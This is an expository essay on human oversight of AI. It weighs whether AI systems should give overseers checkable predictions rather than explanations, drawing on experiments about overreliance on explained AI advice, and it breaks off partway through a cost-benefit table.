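# Should AI systems give overseers checkable predictions instead of explanations?

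## What an overseer can be shown, and how to tell whether it helps

Human oversight of AI means assigning people to watch what an AI system does and to step in when its output is wrong or harmful. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a deliberate activity and a role that somebody must hold, and judges its success by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human overseers for high-risk systems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard every legal regime relies on, and asks what must be true of the human for that safeguard to be real.

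An overseer is the person who must accept, reject or correct what an AI system says or does, often without being able to produce the answer alone. Organisations adopt AI systems hoping for better decisions than their own experts make, then appoint those experts to check the results. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) finds this irony typical of some areas of medical diagnosis. Gaube and colleagues warn that poor design can leave overseers responsible for preventing harm they have no power to prevent.

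For about a decade, the usual way to help overseers judge an AI's answer has been to have the AI explain it. In many experiments, however, explanations have made people more likely to accept wrong answers as well as right ones. The AI could instead state concrete predictions that the overseer can check.

### One recommendation in five formats

Suppose a hospital gives every adult on a certain antibiotic a dose every 12 hours. The drug leaves the body through the kidneys and can damage them if too much builds up in the blood. An AI system recommends a dose every 24 hours for patients over 70, and the hospital's chief pharmacist has to accept or reject the advice. The advice is right if the longer interval reduces kidney damage without letting more infections persist. The case and its figures are fictional.

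| Format | What the pharmacist sees |
|---|---|
| Bare answer | "Change the rule. Give patients over 70 the drug every 24 hours instead of every 12." |
| Answer with confidence | The same sentences, followed by: "Probability that this change is right: 85%." |
| Explanation | The answer, followed by: "Kidney function declines with age, so the drug leaves older patients' blood more slowly. A dose after 12 hours arrives while much of the last one remains. The drug builds up and can injure the kidneys. A longer interval lets the level fall." |
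| Evidence | No recommendation and no reasoning. The screen holds the manufacturer's page on kidney function, the abstracts of two trials, and a table of blood levels from the hospital's own laboratory. |
| Checkable predictions | The answer, followed by two statements to check today: "In last year's laboratory records, 35% to 45% of patients over 70 on this drug had a blood level above the safety limit on day three. Among patients under 50 the share was below 10%." Then two to check in a month: "If Ward 6 adopts the new interval on 1 March, at most 15% of its patients over 70 on the drug will exceed the limit on day three, by the laboratory's count on 31 March. At most 5% will need a second antibiotic." |

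A designer can combine these formats, but the pharmacist has to use each one differently. The confidence figure is useful only if the AI's 85% answers are right about 85% of the time, a property forecasters call calibration. The explanation here is a short argument in words; in other systems it might be highlighted inputs or a long derivation. Evidence leaves the judgement entirely to the reader, and people seem to use it differently from explanations. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who drew on the evidence reported relying less on the AI, while those who drew on its explanations reported relying more. These correlations were small, and they may arise simply because people who already distrust an AI are more likely to read the sources.

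A prediction is checkable when it concerns something observable and is precise enough that a named check can show it to be false. It also needs a set time and rule for judging it true or false. The pharmacist can settle the first two statements with one database query. The other two are forecasts of what will happen if Ward 6 adopts the new rule, so nobody can settle them if it keeps the old one. Even if the ward adopts the new rule, it may see only twenty such patients in a month. If the true rate is exactly 15%, more than three of the twenty would exceed the limit about 35% of the time by chance, and a sound recommendation would appear to have failed.

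The word "prediction" is ambiguous here because machine-learning researchers commonly use it to mean the AI's answer. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), an experiment with explanations from large language models (LLMs), uses "Prediction Alone" for the condition that the table above lists as a bare answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) has a "prediction" stage in which participants see the AI's answer. A finding that people did no better with explanations than with "predictions" in this sense is not evidence for or against checkable predictions.

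### Overreliance, underreliance and discrimination

An overseer can err by accepting a wrong AI answer (overreliance) or rejecting a right one (underreliance). Discrimination is how much more often an overseer accepts right answers than wrong ones. An overseer who accepts 90% of both has a discrimination of zero, however good the AI is, and adds nothing as a check on it.

Suppose an overseer who sees only the AI's answers accepts 70% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. With explanations, the same overseer accepts 85% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Acceptance rises more for wrong answers than for right ones, so discrimination, the gap between the two rates, falls from 30 percentage points to 25. Suppose also that the AI is right 80% of the time over 1,000 decisions, each with two options, so that rejecting a wrong answer yields the right decision.

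| Of 1,000 decisions | Bare answers | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 560 | 680 |
| Right answers rejected (underreliance) | 240 | 120 |
| Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | 80 | 120 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 120 | 80 |
| Answers accepted overall | 64% | 80% |
| Discrimination | 30 points | 25 points |
| Correct final decisions | 68% | 76% |

Final accuracy improves by eight points, while the number of AI errors that go uncaught rises by half. Accuracy improves because the AI gives four right answers for every wrong one, so a 15-point gain on the right ones outweighs a 20-point loss on the wrong ones. If p is the share of the AI's answers that are right, accuracy changes by 15p − 20(1 − p) points, which is positive whenever p exceeds about 57%. With an AI that is right half the time, the same change in behaviour would lower accuracy by 2.5 points.

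Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, relate a person's final accuracy to the AI's own. Final accuracy is the share of decisions in which the person correctly accepts the AI's answer plus the share in which they correctly override it. The AI's accuracy is the share of correct acceptances plus the share of wrong overrides, since the AI was right in both. The difference between the two is correct overrides minus wrong overrides, so a human improves on the AI only when correct overrides outnumber wrong ones. In the table, wrong overrides outnumber correct ones by 240 to 120 with bare answers and by 120 to 80 with explanations. This overseer would have reached 80% by accepting everything, and the explanations helped mainly by bringing them closer to accepting everything. As Schoeffer and colleagues point out, a rise in accuracy may come solely from people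 accepting more.

The drop from 30 points to 25 should be read with some caution. Psychologists who study how people tell a signal from noise often use another measure, d′ (d-prime), which allows for the way percentages squeeze together near 0 and 100. On the usual assumptions, d′ is about 0.78 in both columns. By this measure, the explanations didn't change the overseer's ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones and only made the overseer more willing to say yes. Neither measure shows an improvement, and the hospital lets through 40 more bad recommendations whichever one is used.

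Researchers do not always report enough to work this out. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that set out to measure whether people relied on AI when they should. Sixteen reported final accuracy, 13 reported overreliance and only eight reported underreliance. Raees and Papangelis also note that people who accept advice they already agreed with haven't shown that they can judge it. A pharmacist who had long thought the interval too short, for example, might accept the AI's advice for that reason alone. To address this, 20 of the 22 experiments asked people for their own decision before showing them the AI's. Twenty also used lay participants or crowd workers, so they provide limited evidence about pharmacists.

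*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a somewhat similar pattern. Explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, and acceptance of correct advice rose from 69.9% to 74.6%. The paper cautions against reading this as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses "overreliance" in a second sense, for a person who follows the AI more often overall than an ideal decision-maker would. An overseer might follow the AI as often as the ideal decision-maker does and still accept its advice in the wrong cases. The framework therefore also compares the person with an ideal reasoner who follows the AI as often as the person does, to show how well the person could have chosen among cases.

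### When a message can expose an error

A message in any format helps an overseer catch errors only if a mistaken AI is less likely than a correct one to be able to send it, or if the overseer can find the flaw in it.

Suppose the advice to the hospital is wrong because the AI has overlooked that the ordering software already lowers the dose for any patient with weak kidneys. Every sentence of the explanation in the table would still be true, since kidney function does decline with age and the drug does build up when doses are too close together. An AI that had missed the software setting would write the same explanation as one that had accounted for it. The pharmacist might still notice the gap if they know about the setting and think of it while reading. Checking the first prediction would reveal the error more directly. If the software has been lowering doses all year, the query will show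 that far fewer than 35% of the older patients exceeded the limit.

Bayes' rule shows how large the difference is. Suppose an AI is right in 80% of such cases, which is odds of 4 to 1. A message multiplies those odds by the probability of seeing it when the answer is right, divided by the probability of seeing it when the answer is wrong. If a fluent explanation is equally likely with right and wrong answers, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1. Suppose instead that the prediction about the records holds up for 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. A successful check then raises the odds to 12 to 1, or 92%. A failed check lowers them to 4 to 7, or about 36%, which gives the pharmacist good reason to stop. A mistaken AI can make such a prediction as easily as a correct one, but its prediction is less likely to survive the check.

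Whether a prediction helps the overseer depends on that ratio, and being checkable doesn't guarantee a useful one. "Patients over 70 have weaker kidneys than patients under 50" is a checkable prediction, but it would come true whether or not the advice was any good. An explanation can also help, by exposing an error directly. If the AI had set out its calculation line by line, starting from the full dose, the pharmacist could have seen the false assumption. How often this happens depends on how much time and effort it takes to find out whether an answer is right.

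Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove a related result. Let X stand for the facts of a case, Ŷ for the AI's answer, and Z for an explanation that a program computes from those two and nothing else. Let R be the best average result that an ideal reasoner could achieve with a given set of information. Then

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ).

An explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner, who could already extract anything it contains. It can only help real people by making up for their limits, as when a highlighted patch on a scan draws a tired doctor's eye to something already visible. Guo and colleagues tested this on hospital data, where the decision was whether to order a biopsy. Perfect use of the case facts would have improved results by roughly 25% over deciding without them. Each of the four kinds of explanation they tested would have improved results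 by substantially less on its own.

The theorem covers an overseer who has all the facts the AI used. A pharmacist who has not read the trials lacks some of those facts, and an explanation may supply them if what it says is true. The two pairs of predictions in the dosing case differ for the same reason. The hospital already has its laboratory records, so a prediction about them works rather like a good explanation, by directing the pharmacist to facts that nobody had looked up. The blood levels of next month's patients are new information that reasoning about the present facts could not have supplied.

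### Why explanations became the default

Attempts to make AI systems explainable go back decades, to rule-based programs. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) dates the organised field to 2016, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began a programme on the "black-box" problem. The successful models of the time were neural networks whose inner workings nobody could read. DARPA funded methods that build an explanation after the model has answered, including LIME, which estimates which inputs most affected a single answer, and Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions of an image that most affected it. The stated aim was for users to trust a system as much as it deserved.

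European law pushed in the same direction. Afroogh and colleagues trace a "right to explanation" for algorithmic decisions to the General Data Protection Regulation, which the EU also adopted in 2016 and which made explainability a matter of compliance. Article 86 of the AI Act now expressly gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III (one category is exempt) and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not apply where other EU law already grants the same right.

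It is less clear than the text suggests when Article 86 takes practical effect. Its application date is 2 August 2026, the general date for the Act. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026, amends the Act to delay some of its rules, citing late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the new timetable covers Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, which contain the classification of high-risk systems and the duty of human oversight. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the date for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so the delay does not seem to apply to it directly. But it depends on a classification that does not yet apply, so it is uncertain how far anyone can invoke it before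 December 2027.

Article 86 also protects the person affected by a decision, who may want to contest it, rather than the overseer. A list of predictions about repayment rates would be a poor answer to an applicant who wants to know why a bank refused the loan. The case against using explanations to catch errors does not apply to using them to help people understand and contest decisions.

### What the case for predictions claims

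Critics of explainable AI have mostly argued for testing instead of explaining. Afroogh and colleagues want communities of experts to verify AI outputs. They compare this with acetaminophen, which doctors prescribe based on clinical trials although how it works is still not fully understood. In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) make a similar case for "validation" in law, but they say developers should still invest in explanations where the cost is reasonable. Both proposals are chiefly about whole systems. A dosing tool, for example, could pass every trial and still be wrong about one hospital with an unusual software setting.

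Checkable predictions would extend testing to individual answers. The claim is that an overseer can check whether the laboratory's figure falls between 35% and 45% without following the AI's reasoning or matching its expertise. Warwick Business School draws a parallel with people, who routinely invent plausible reasons for what they did because they have no access to the process that produced it. Their justifications are useful to others because others probe them and check them for consistency. This supports testing what an AI says, but an overseer could also do that by cross-examining an explanation.

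*The Scientist AI*, from the AI safety research nonprofit LawZero, proposes a system that answers questions about consequences, states its uncertainty, and could act as a guardrail on other AI systems. One of its sample questions is whether steering left will avoid a collision with a child. If the car did steer left, the answer would be clear within seconds. Another is whether running a piece of code will "pose a security risk". To check that answer, someone would first have to decide what counts as a risk and how long to wait for one.

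## Medical students and other people shown explanations of wrong advice

Most of the evidence against explanations comes from experiments in which people solve problems with an AI's advice and some of them also see its reasons. The researchers compare the two groups separately on cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with 257 medical students in China, who made 3,855 decisions in total.

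Each student answered 15 exam questions, each describing a patient and listing five drugs, only one of them correct. The student divided 100 points among the drugs, saw a recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4o, then divided the points again. A random draw decided which students also saw explanations. Under the scoring rule, students earned the most by stating the probabilities they really held. GPT-4o answered 73.4% of the question bank correctly, while the students averaged 61.7% on similar questions without help.

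One question concerned a 68-year-old man with a past heart attack and raised blood fats. GPT-4o gave 70% to atorvastatin, a statin, and 30% to fenofibrate, which works mainly on triglycerides. Its explanation compared his test results with the recommended limits and then asserted that statins are the first-choice treatment for patients at very high risk. The choice depends on that last claim, but a student who doubts it can't check it against anything in the explanation.

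Khanna and colleagues measured accuracy as the probability that a student finally put on the correct drug.

| | No explanation | Explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

Wrong recommendations did a lot of damage even without explanations. An earlier draft of the paper, *AI Transparency Paradox*, reports results for students whose first choice was the correct drug and who then received wrong advice. They initially put about 80% on the correct drug. That fell to 35.7% after a recommendation without an explanation, and to 21.3% after one with an explanation. The explanation increased the harm, but removing it would not have made these students reliable overseers.

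### The net effect at different error rates

If e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, explanations change overall accuracy, in percentage points, by

6.3(1 − e) − 4.9e = 6.3 − 11.2e.

At GPT-4o's error rate of about 27%, that is a gain of 3.3 points. The gain disappears at an error rate of about 56%.

| AI error rate | All students | Accurate but unsure students |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +5.7 | +2.8 |
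| 10% | +5.2 | +2.0 |
| 27% | +3.3 | −0.7 |
| 40% | +1.8 | −2.8 |
| 50% | +0.7 | −4.4 |
| 70% | −1.5 | −7.6 |

The right-hand column uses the draft's figures for students who were more accurate than most before seeing the advice, but less certain. They gained 3.6 points from explanations of right advice and lost 12.4 from explanations of wrong advice, so explanations stop helping them on balance when 22.5% of the advice is wrong. The draft reports a net gain of 1.0 point for this group, but its own formula gives the loss of 0.7 shown here. The loss of 12.4 points also has a standard error of 4.9, so the true figure could be much smaller. Still, a hospital would probably want overseers like these students, who know the subject and are willing to doubt themselves.

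The calculation assumes that people respond to explanations the same way however often the AI is wrong. Students who kept noticing its errors would probably start to trust its explanations less, so the rows far from 27% are rough estimates. The calculation also gives equal weight to a point gained and a point lost. At 27% errors, right advice adds 4.6 points and wrong advice subtracts 1.3, so explanations would still be worth having unless a lost point did about three and a half times as much harm as a gained point did good. That ratio is quite possible for some drugs and unlikely for others.

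Explanations of correct advice may also help less in other settings. In a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that misleading explanations lowered accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. If correct explanations truly had no benefit, showing explanations would lower overall accuracy whenever some of the advice was wrong.

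Khanna and colleagues suggest showing explanations selectively. They calculate that showing them only to less skilled doctors would produce 43% more benefit than showing them to everyone. To do this, a hospital would have to know in advance which of its doctors were less skilled.

They also tested whether stating the AI's uncertainty would protect people. Half the students saw a single recommended drug, and half saw the AI's top two with a probability for each. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, students who saw probabilities put 18.2% on the correct drug, compared with 10.4% for those who saw a single recommendation. Some of this gain may come from seeing a second option, which could be the right one. Adding an explanation reduced the 18.2% to 11.6%. Khanna and colleagues conclude that explanations do more harm when they accompany probabilities, since they lowered the figure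 by 6.6 points in that group and 3.1 in the other. But the difference of 3.5 points has a standard error of about 3.2, so it could easily be chance.

### Earlier experiments, and an AI no better than its users

Before 2021, many studies had reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people using it. In one of their examples, an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, crowd workers estimated house prices with statistical models that displayed the features behind each estimate. On average, people working alone were off by $331,000, people with a model by $232,000, and the model alone by $200,000. Participants would have done better by copying the model every time, so their improvement is no evidence that they could spot its mistakes.

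Bansal and colleagues therefore chose problems on which the AI and its users were about equally good. One task was to classify beer and book reviews as positive or negative. The AI was right 84% of the time, while people working alone in pilot tests scored 87% on beer reviews and 85% on book reviews. On questions from the US law school admission test, the AI scored 65% and people 67%. About 100 crowd workers in each condition then judged 50 reviews or answered 20 law questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or short written arguments for the law questions.

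On beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence were 89% accurate, better than either the AI or people working alone. Adding explanations did not improve on this (88%) and brought no significant gain on the other two tasks. On beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these two effects roughly cancelled out in the averages.

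For book reviews, by contrast, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by 5% on the cases the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspect this is because most people could judge those reviews correctly without help. People may have learned to discount the AI after seeing it make obvious mistakes.

The team also tried explaining the AI's second choice as well as its first whenever its confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final accuracy did not improve. They may have become suspicious of the AI's answer without knowing the right one. Replacing the machine's highlights with ones a human had chosen did not help much either, so the quality of the explanations was probably not the main obstacle.

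### Explanations written by language models

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* tested explanations in fluent prose, rather than highlighted words, in 2026. Its 320 participants predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Some saw only GPT-4o's answer. The others also saw an explanation, which the researchers had asked GPT-4o to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

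The researchers expected more persuasive explanations to make people follow the AI more and decide less accurately. In fact accuracy hardly differed between the groups. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none, but the most extreme style did not push them any further, perhaps because readers found it overdone. An ordinary explanation was enough to raise reliance, without any attempt at salesmanship. (Models trained to win the approval of human raters are a separate worry, which comes up with debate.)

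Much of the extra reliance was on wrong answers, which would explain why people followed a fairly accurate AI more often but got no more decisions right. The researchers looked at this only after seeing the main results, and they treat it as exploratory. When people saw only the AI's answers, 30% were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 24% when they saw extremely persuasive explanations. That difference could easily be due to chance.

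A field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for solutions to social problems, came closer to real work. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 evaluators screen 48 submissions to a health competition, making 3,002 decisions in total. According to Harvard Business School, 72 of the evaluators were experts and 156 were community volunteers. Some had no AI help, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

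In a 2025 conference abstract, Lane and colleagues report that people given AI recommendations made better decisions than people working alone, whether or not the recommendations came with rationales. The rationales made evaluators comply more often. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a later version's finding that bare recommendations improved decisions and narrative explanations did not. The two versions differ on whether explained advice was better than no AI, but in both, explanations brought no improvement over bare recommendations.

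In the later version, as Wright describes it, the effect was strongest when the AI recommended rejection. Evaluators who read a rationale turned down more submissions that an independent expert panel would have advanced. Such errors are hard to notice because rejected projects rarely get the chance to succeed. But the panel's view is also a judgement, so the experiment shows that explanations led evaluators away from expert opinion, which is weaker evidence than a record of which projects later succeeded.

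### Why a wrong explanation persuades

People have some reason to trust a good explanation. Khanna and colleagues cite work by Graeber, Roth and Schesch (2024) showing that when people explain things to one another, explanations help true answers spread more than false ones. Someone who knows the answer tends to give a fuller explanation, while someone who doesn't may hesitate or hedge. A language model can write equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers, so people who rely on these cues can misjudge its answers.

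Khanna and colleagues put this into a formula. Suppose an AI picks one of five drugs, is right with probability μ, and spreads its errors evenly over the other four. Its recommendation should multiply the odds that the drug is correct by μ divided by (1 − μ)/4. For μ = 0.73 that is about 11. An explanation that is equally good whether the AI is right or wrong should leave this number alone. In their model, people instead multiply it again by

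exp(λq),

where q is how good the explanation seems and λ is how easily such things sway the reader. That explanations are equally good in both cases is an assumption of the model, and a plausible one for the short medical arguments in the experiment.

Khanna and colleagues calculated the AI accuracy implied by how far each student moved their points. The AI's true accuracy was 73%.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
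|---|---|---|
| AI right | 83.9% | 88.2% |
| AI wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% |

Students trusted the AI too much even without explanations. Explanations added about four points of unearned trust when the AI was right and about three when it was wrong. It is as if students treated the explanation as evidence that multiplied the odds by about 1.4 in the first case and 1.2 in the second, although under the model it should not change the odds at all.

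The experiment gives good evidence that explanations made students defer more, but rather weak evidence about whether explanations made them worse at telling good advice from bad. Khanna and colleagues argue that explanations did make students worse at this, because they increased the size of students' revisions more when the advice was wrong than when it was right. But students who get wrong advice are more likely to have disagreed with it at first, and so have further to move. The implied accuracies in the table also rose slightly more for right advice.

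In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students examined chest X-rays with different kinds of AI explanation, and explanations in words led them to rely too much on the AI. When the AI's answer was wrong, even correct explanations led people to agree with it. The pharmacist in the dosing example could be misled in the same way.

People might also take length as a sign of competence, but there is little evidence for this. According to the 2026 persuasion experiment's review of earlier work, models write at different lengths when asked for different persuasive styles, and forcing them to be brief can make them less persuasive. The explanations in the experiment had similar average lengths, so it cannot isolate the effect of length.

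A trivia tournament provides better evidence on what readers respond to. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced players working with 16 AI systems. In one part of the game, a team settled on its own answer, saw two AIs' answers, confidence and explanations, and then chose a final answer. The researchers measured 57 features of the explanations and tested how well each one alone predicted whether the AI was right and whether the players chose its answer.

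A language model's rating of how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question predicted whether the answer was right with 76% accuracy, and its rating of how coherent the reasoning was did so with 72% accuracy. Players' choices followed more superficial features, such as the presence of quotations (70%) and word overlap (63%). Whether the explanation tied its reasons to specific evidence in the question was the only feature among the six best predictors of both correctness and players' choices.

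These are correlations, and players may have chosen explanations with quotations because of some other feature that tended to accompany the quotations. Explanations also seem to have mattered less than other signals. A researcher who watched the recordings attributed 54.8% of teams' answer changes to agreement between the AIs and 4.4% to explanations. The players were also hard to mislead. They gave up a correct answer for an AI's wrong one 1.7% of the time, less often than they failed to adopt a correct AI answer when their own was wrong (3.9%). They had expertise and a second AI to compare with, while the medical students had neither.

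### Explanations and the feeling of knowing

Explanations also raise people's confidence in their own decisions. Khanna and colleagues measured this by squaring the probabilities a student gave to the five drugs and adding them up. The total is 1 for a student who is certain of one drug and 0.2 for one who considers all five equally likely. When the AI was wrong, the average was 0.840 without explanations and 0.886 with them, roughly equivalent to being 92% and 94% sure of one drug. Students were far too confident in both cases, and those shown explanations were also less accurate.

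Some of this may not depend on what the explanation contains. Before seeing each recommendation, students predicted how much it would sharpen their views, and those in the explanation groups gave predictions about three points higher on a 100-point scale. By the second question these students had already seen an explanation, so their expectations may partly reflect experience.

Psychologists had found the same tendency without AI. Bansal and colleagues cite earlier research in which listeners came to agree with human explanations even when the explanations were wrong. In Wright's account, the later MIT Solve paper suggests an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people feel they understand a decision because they have read a convincing story about it, and then stop checking. The same paper reports fewer cases in which evaluators rightly overruled the AI. This is consistent with the illusion,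 but people who trusted the AI more for any other reason would behave the same way.

People are also poor judges of whether an explanation has helped them. In Bansal and colleagues' beer-review task, some people saw phrases highlighted by a human, including one for the opposite answer when the AI was unsure. Of this group, 70% said the AI's assistance was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, but their final accuracy was not significantly better. An organisation that chose between the two displays by asking its staff would pick the explanations.

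### Wrong reasons for right advice

An AI can also recommend the right thing for a bad reason. If the overseer accepts the recommendation, this would count as a success in a tally of accepted and rejected answers. *Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024) tested how people perform after receiving such advice. In the study, 160 people identified the architectural styles of buildings with no AI help, with advice alone, with advice and a correct explanation, or with correct advice and an incorrect explanation. They later did the task without help.

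People who had seen incorrect explanations did worse once they no longer had the AI's help. Their descriptions of their own reasoning showed that they had picked up faulty rules for telling the styles apart. They also did worse while the AI was still helping them, even though its advice was correct.

For an overseer, the damage could build up. A pharmacist who accepts a sound dosing rule along with a false explanation of why it works may apply that explanation to later cases, including one where the AI is wrong and the pharmacist's own knowledge is the only safeguard. Novices are at greater risk than experts, who already have rules of their own, and the participants in this study were learning the task as they went.

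### Experts, practice and rare errors

Most of the people in these experiments were students, volunteers or crowd workers. Some evidence suggests that experts resist wrong advice better. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared lay users with primary care physicians on skin conditions. Explanations from a language model helped lay users by about 13% when the AI was right and hurt them by about 21% when it was wrong, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Experienced physicians' performance stayed stable even when bad advice came with convincing reasons. Both groups did worse on cases the AI got wrong when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view.

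Expertise does not always protect people, though. Researchers at the University of Michigan gave clinicians biased AI models with explanations that highlighted what the AI relied on, including irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians still performed much worse, and the explanations did not help them recover. Experts can fail to use an explanation that reveals a visible flaw, perhaps because nobody has told them what a flaw would look like. Experiments with mazes and logic puzzles show that how easily people can check an explanation matters a great deal.

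The tasks were also short. Bansal and colleagues' participants spent around 17 seconds on a review and a minute on a law question, and Khanna and colleagues' students finished everything in an hour. A pharmacist deciding on a rule for a whole hospital would have days, and could ask a colleague. Practice may also help. In the trivia tournament, the share of wrong final answers in rounds with AI advice fell from 28% to 18% as the rounds went on, and teams became much better at choosing between two AIs that disagreed. But in two of the experiments, the one on reviews and law questions and the one on persuasive styles, participants learned after every decision whether they had been right. Few overseers get that kind of feedback, so they may learn less from practice.

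The error rates in these experiments are the hardest thing to apply to real work. Bansal and colleagues chose problems so that the AI would be wrong on 16% of the reviews. The 27% in the medical experiment came from GPT-4o's performance on exam questions, and newer models would make fewer mistakes. With fewer mistakes, the formula above predicts a larger net benefit from explanations, but it assumes that the remaining mistakes would be as easy to spot as the old ones. They would probably be harder to spot, since an AI that improves is likely to stop making its obvious mistakes first. An overseer who sees one error in a few hundred cases may also stop looking for them, and none of these experiments ran long enough to find out.

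## Mazes and logic puzzles: when an explanation can be checked

The best evidence for explanations comes from experiments in which people looked for the way out of a maze. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five experiments with 731 online workers in total. They suspected that explanations had failed in earlier studies because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. They therefore varied how much time and effort people needed to check whether an answer was right.

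### Five experiments with mazes

Each maze had four possible exits, only one of them correct. A simulated AI picked the correct exit 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw the route it had supposedly taken, shown in one of four forms.

| Explanation | What it looked like when the AI was wrong |
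|---|---|
| Written directions | A list of steps ("left, up, right…") that led through a wall |
| Highlighted path | The whole route drawn on the maze, wall crossing included |
| Incomplete path | The route drawn only as far as the wall |
| Two-colour path | The whole route, turning blue after the wall |

The first experiment (340 people) compared bare answers with highlighted paths on easy (10 × 10), medium (25 × 25) and hard (50 × 50) mazes. With bare answers, people accepted many more wrong exits on the medium mazes than on the easy ones. The path made no clear difference on either, although the researchers had expected it to help on the medium mazes. It reduced overreliance on the hard mazes. If the paper's estimates are log-odds, as is natural for a yes-or-no outcome, the odds of accepting a wrong exit there were about 5.7 times as high without the path (95% interval 2.4 to 16). Final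 accuracy on the hard mazes was also higher with the path, though the researchers had not planned that analysis.

In the second experiment, 170 new participants received written directions. They accepted more wrong answers than people with highlighted paths, on both medium and hard mazes, and about as many as people with no explanation. The directions contained the same information as the path, but participants had to trace each step across the grid to use them. Unlike the medical explanations from GPT-4o, the directions didn't increase trust, perhaps because a list of turns contains no argument.

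The third experiment was designed to make errors impossible to miss. None of the 15 people who saw two-colour paths accepted a wrong answer. Each saw three wrong answers, and zero acceptances in 45 chances is still compatible with a true acceptance rate of about 6%. To change the colour at the wall, the software also has to detect where the route went wrong, and a system that can do this could withhold the answer instead. People did better with the incomplete path than with the bare answer, but not clearly better than with the ordinary highlighted path.

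Higher pay also reduced how often people accepted wrong answers. In the fourth experiment, 114 people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each hard maze they got right. On the same log-odds reading, the higher payment cut the odds of accepting a wrong answer by a factor of about 2.5, while the highlighted path cut them by a factor of about 12. Making the answer easy to check seems to have reduced these errors more than raising the payment fiftyfold.

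The last experiment (76 people) measured how much participants valued an explanation. They could earn 100 credits for doing a maze with only the AI's answer, or fewer credits for doing it with an explanation as well. The software adjusted the lower offer over five rounds to find the amount at which each person was roughly indifferent between the two. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. Someone who meant to accept every answer would have had no reason to give up credits for either kind of explanation.

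These results come from a task that suited the idea very well, because every right answer came with a valid route and every wrong one with a route through a wall. Checking the route therefore always revealed an error. The team had also registered two earlier studies, in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages and the explanation highlighted the relevant text. They stopped both early because no large effect appeared, and did not report the figures. They think the task was too easy, since many participants said they had just skimmed the text. That may be right, but the published evidence comes from the task on which the idea worked.

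### What a check costs and what it is worth

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people decide, perhaps without noticing, whether checking is worth the effort. They describe this cost-benefit model only in words, but it is easy to put into symbols. Let B be what a right answer is worth to the participant, p the probability that the AI is right, and q the probability that the participant gets it right alone. Let s be the effort of solving the maze and v the verification cost, both in the same units as B. The three options are then worth

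accept: pB

solve alone: qB − s

check, and solve if the AI is wrong: pB + (1 − p)(qB − s) − v.

This assumes that a check always reveals a wrong answer. Checking is better than accepting when

v < (1 − p)(qB − s).

Suppose, using invented costs, that a right answer is worth 50 cents and the AI is right 80% of the time. Solving a hard maze takes 20 cents' worth of effort, and the participant succeeds 80% of the time. Following written directions takes 10 cents' worth, and following a highlighted path takes 1 cent's worth. Solving an easy maze also takes 1 cent's worth, and the participant always succeeds.

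| | Accept | Solve alone | Check | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
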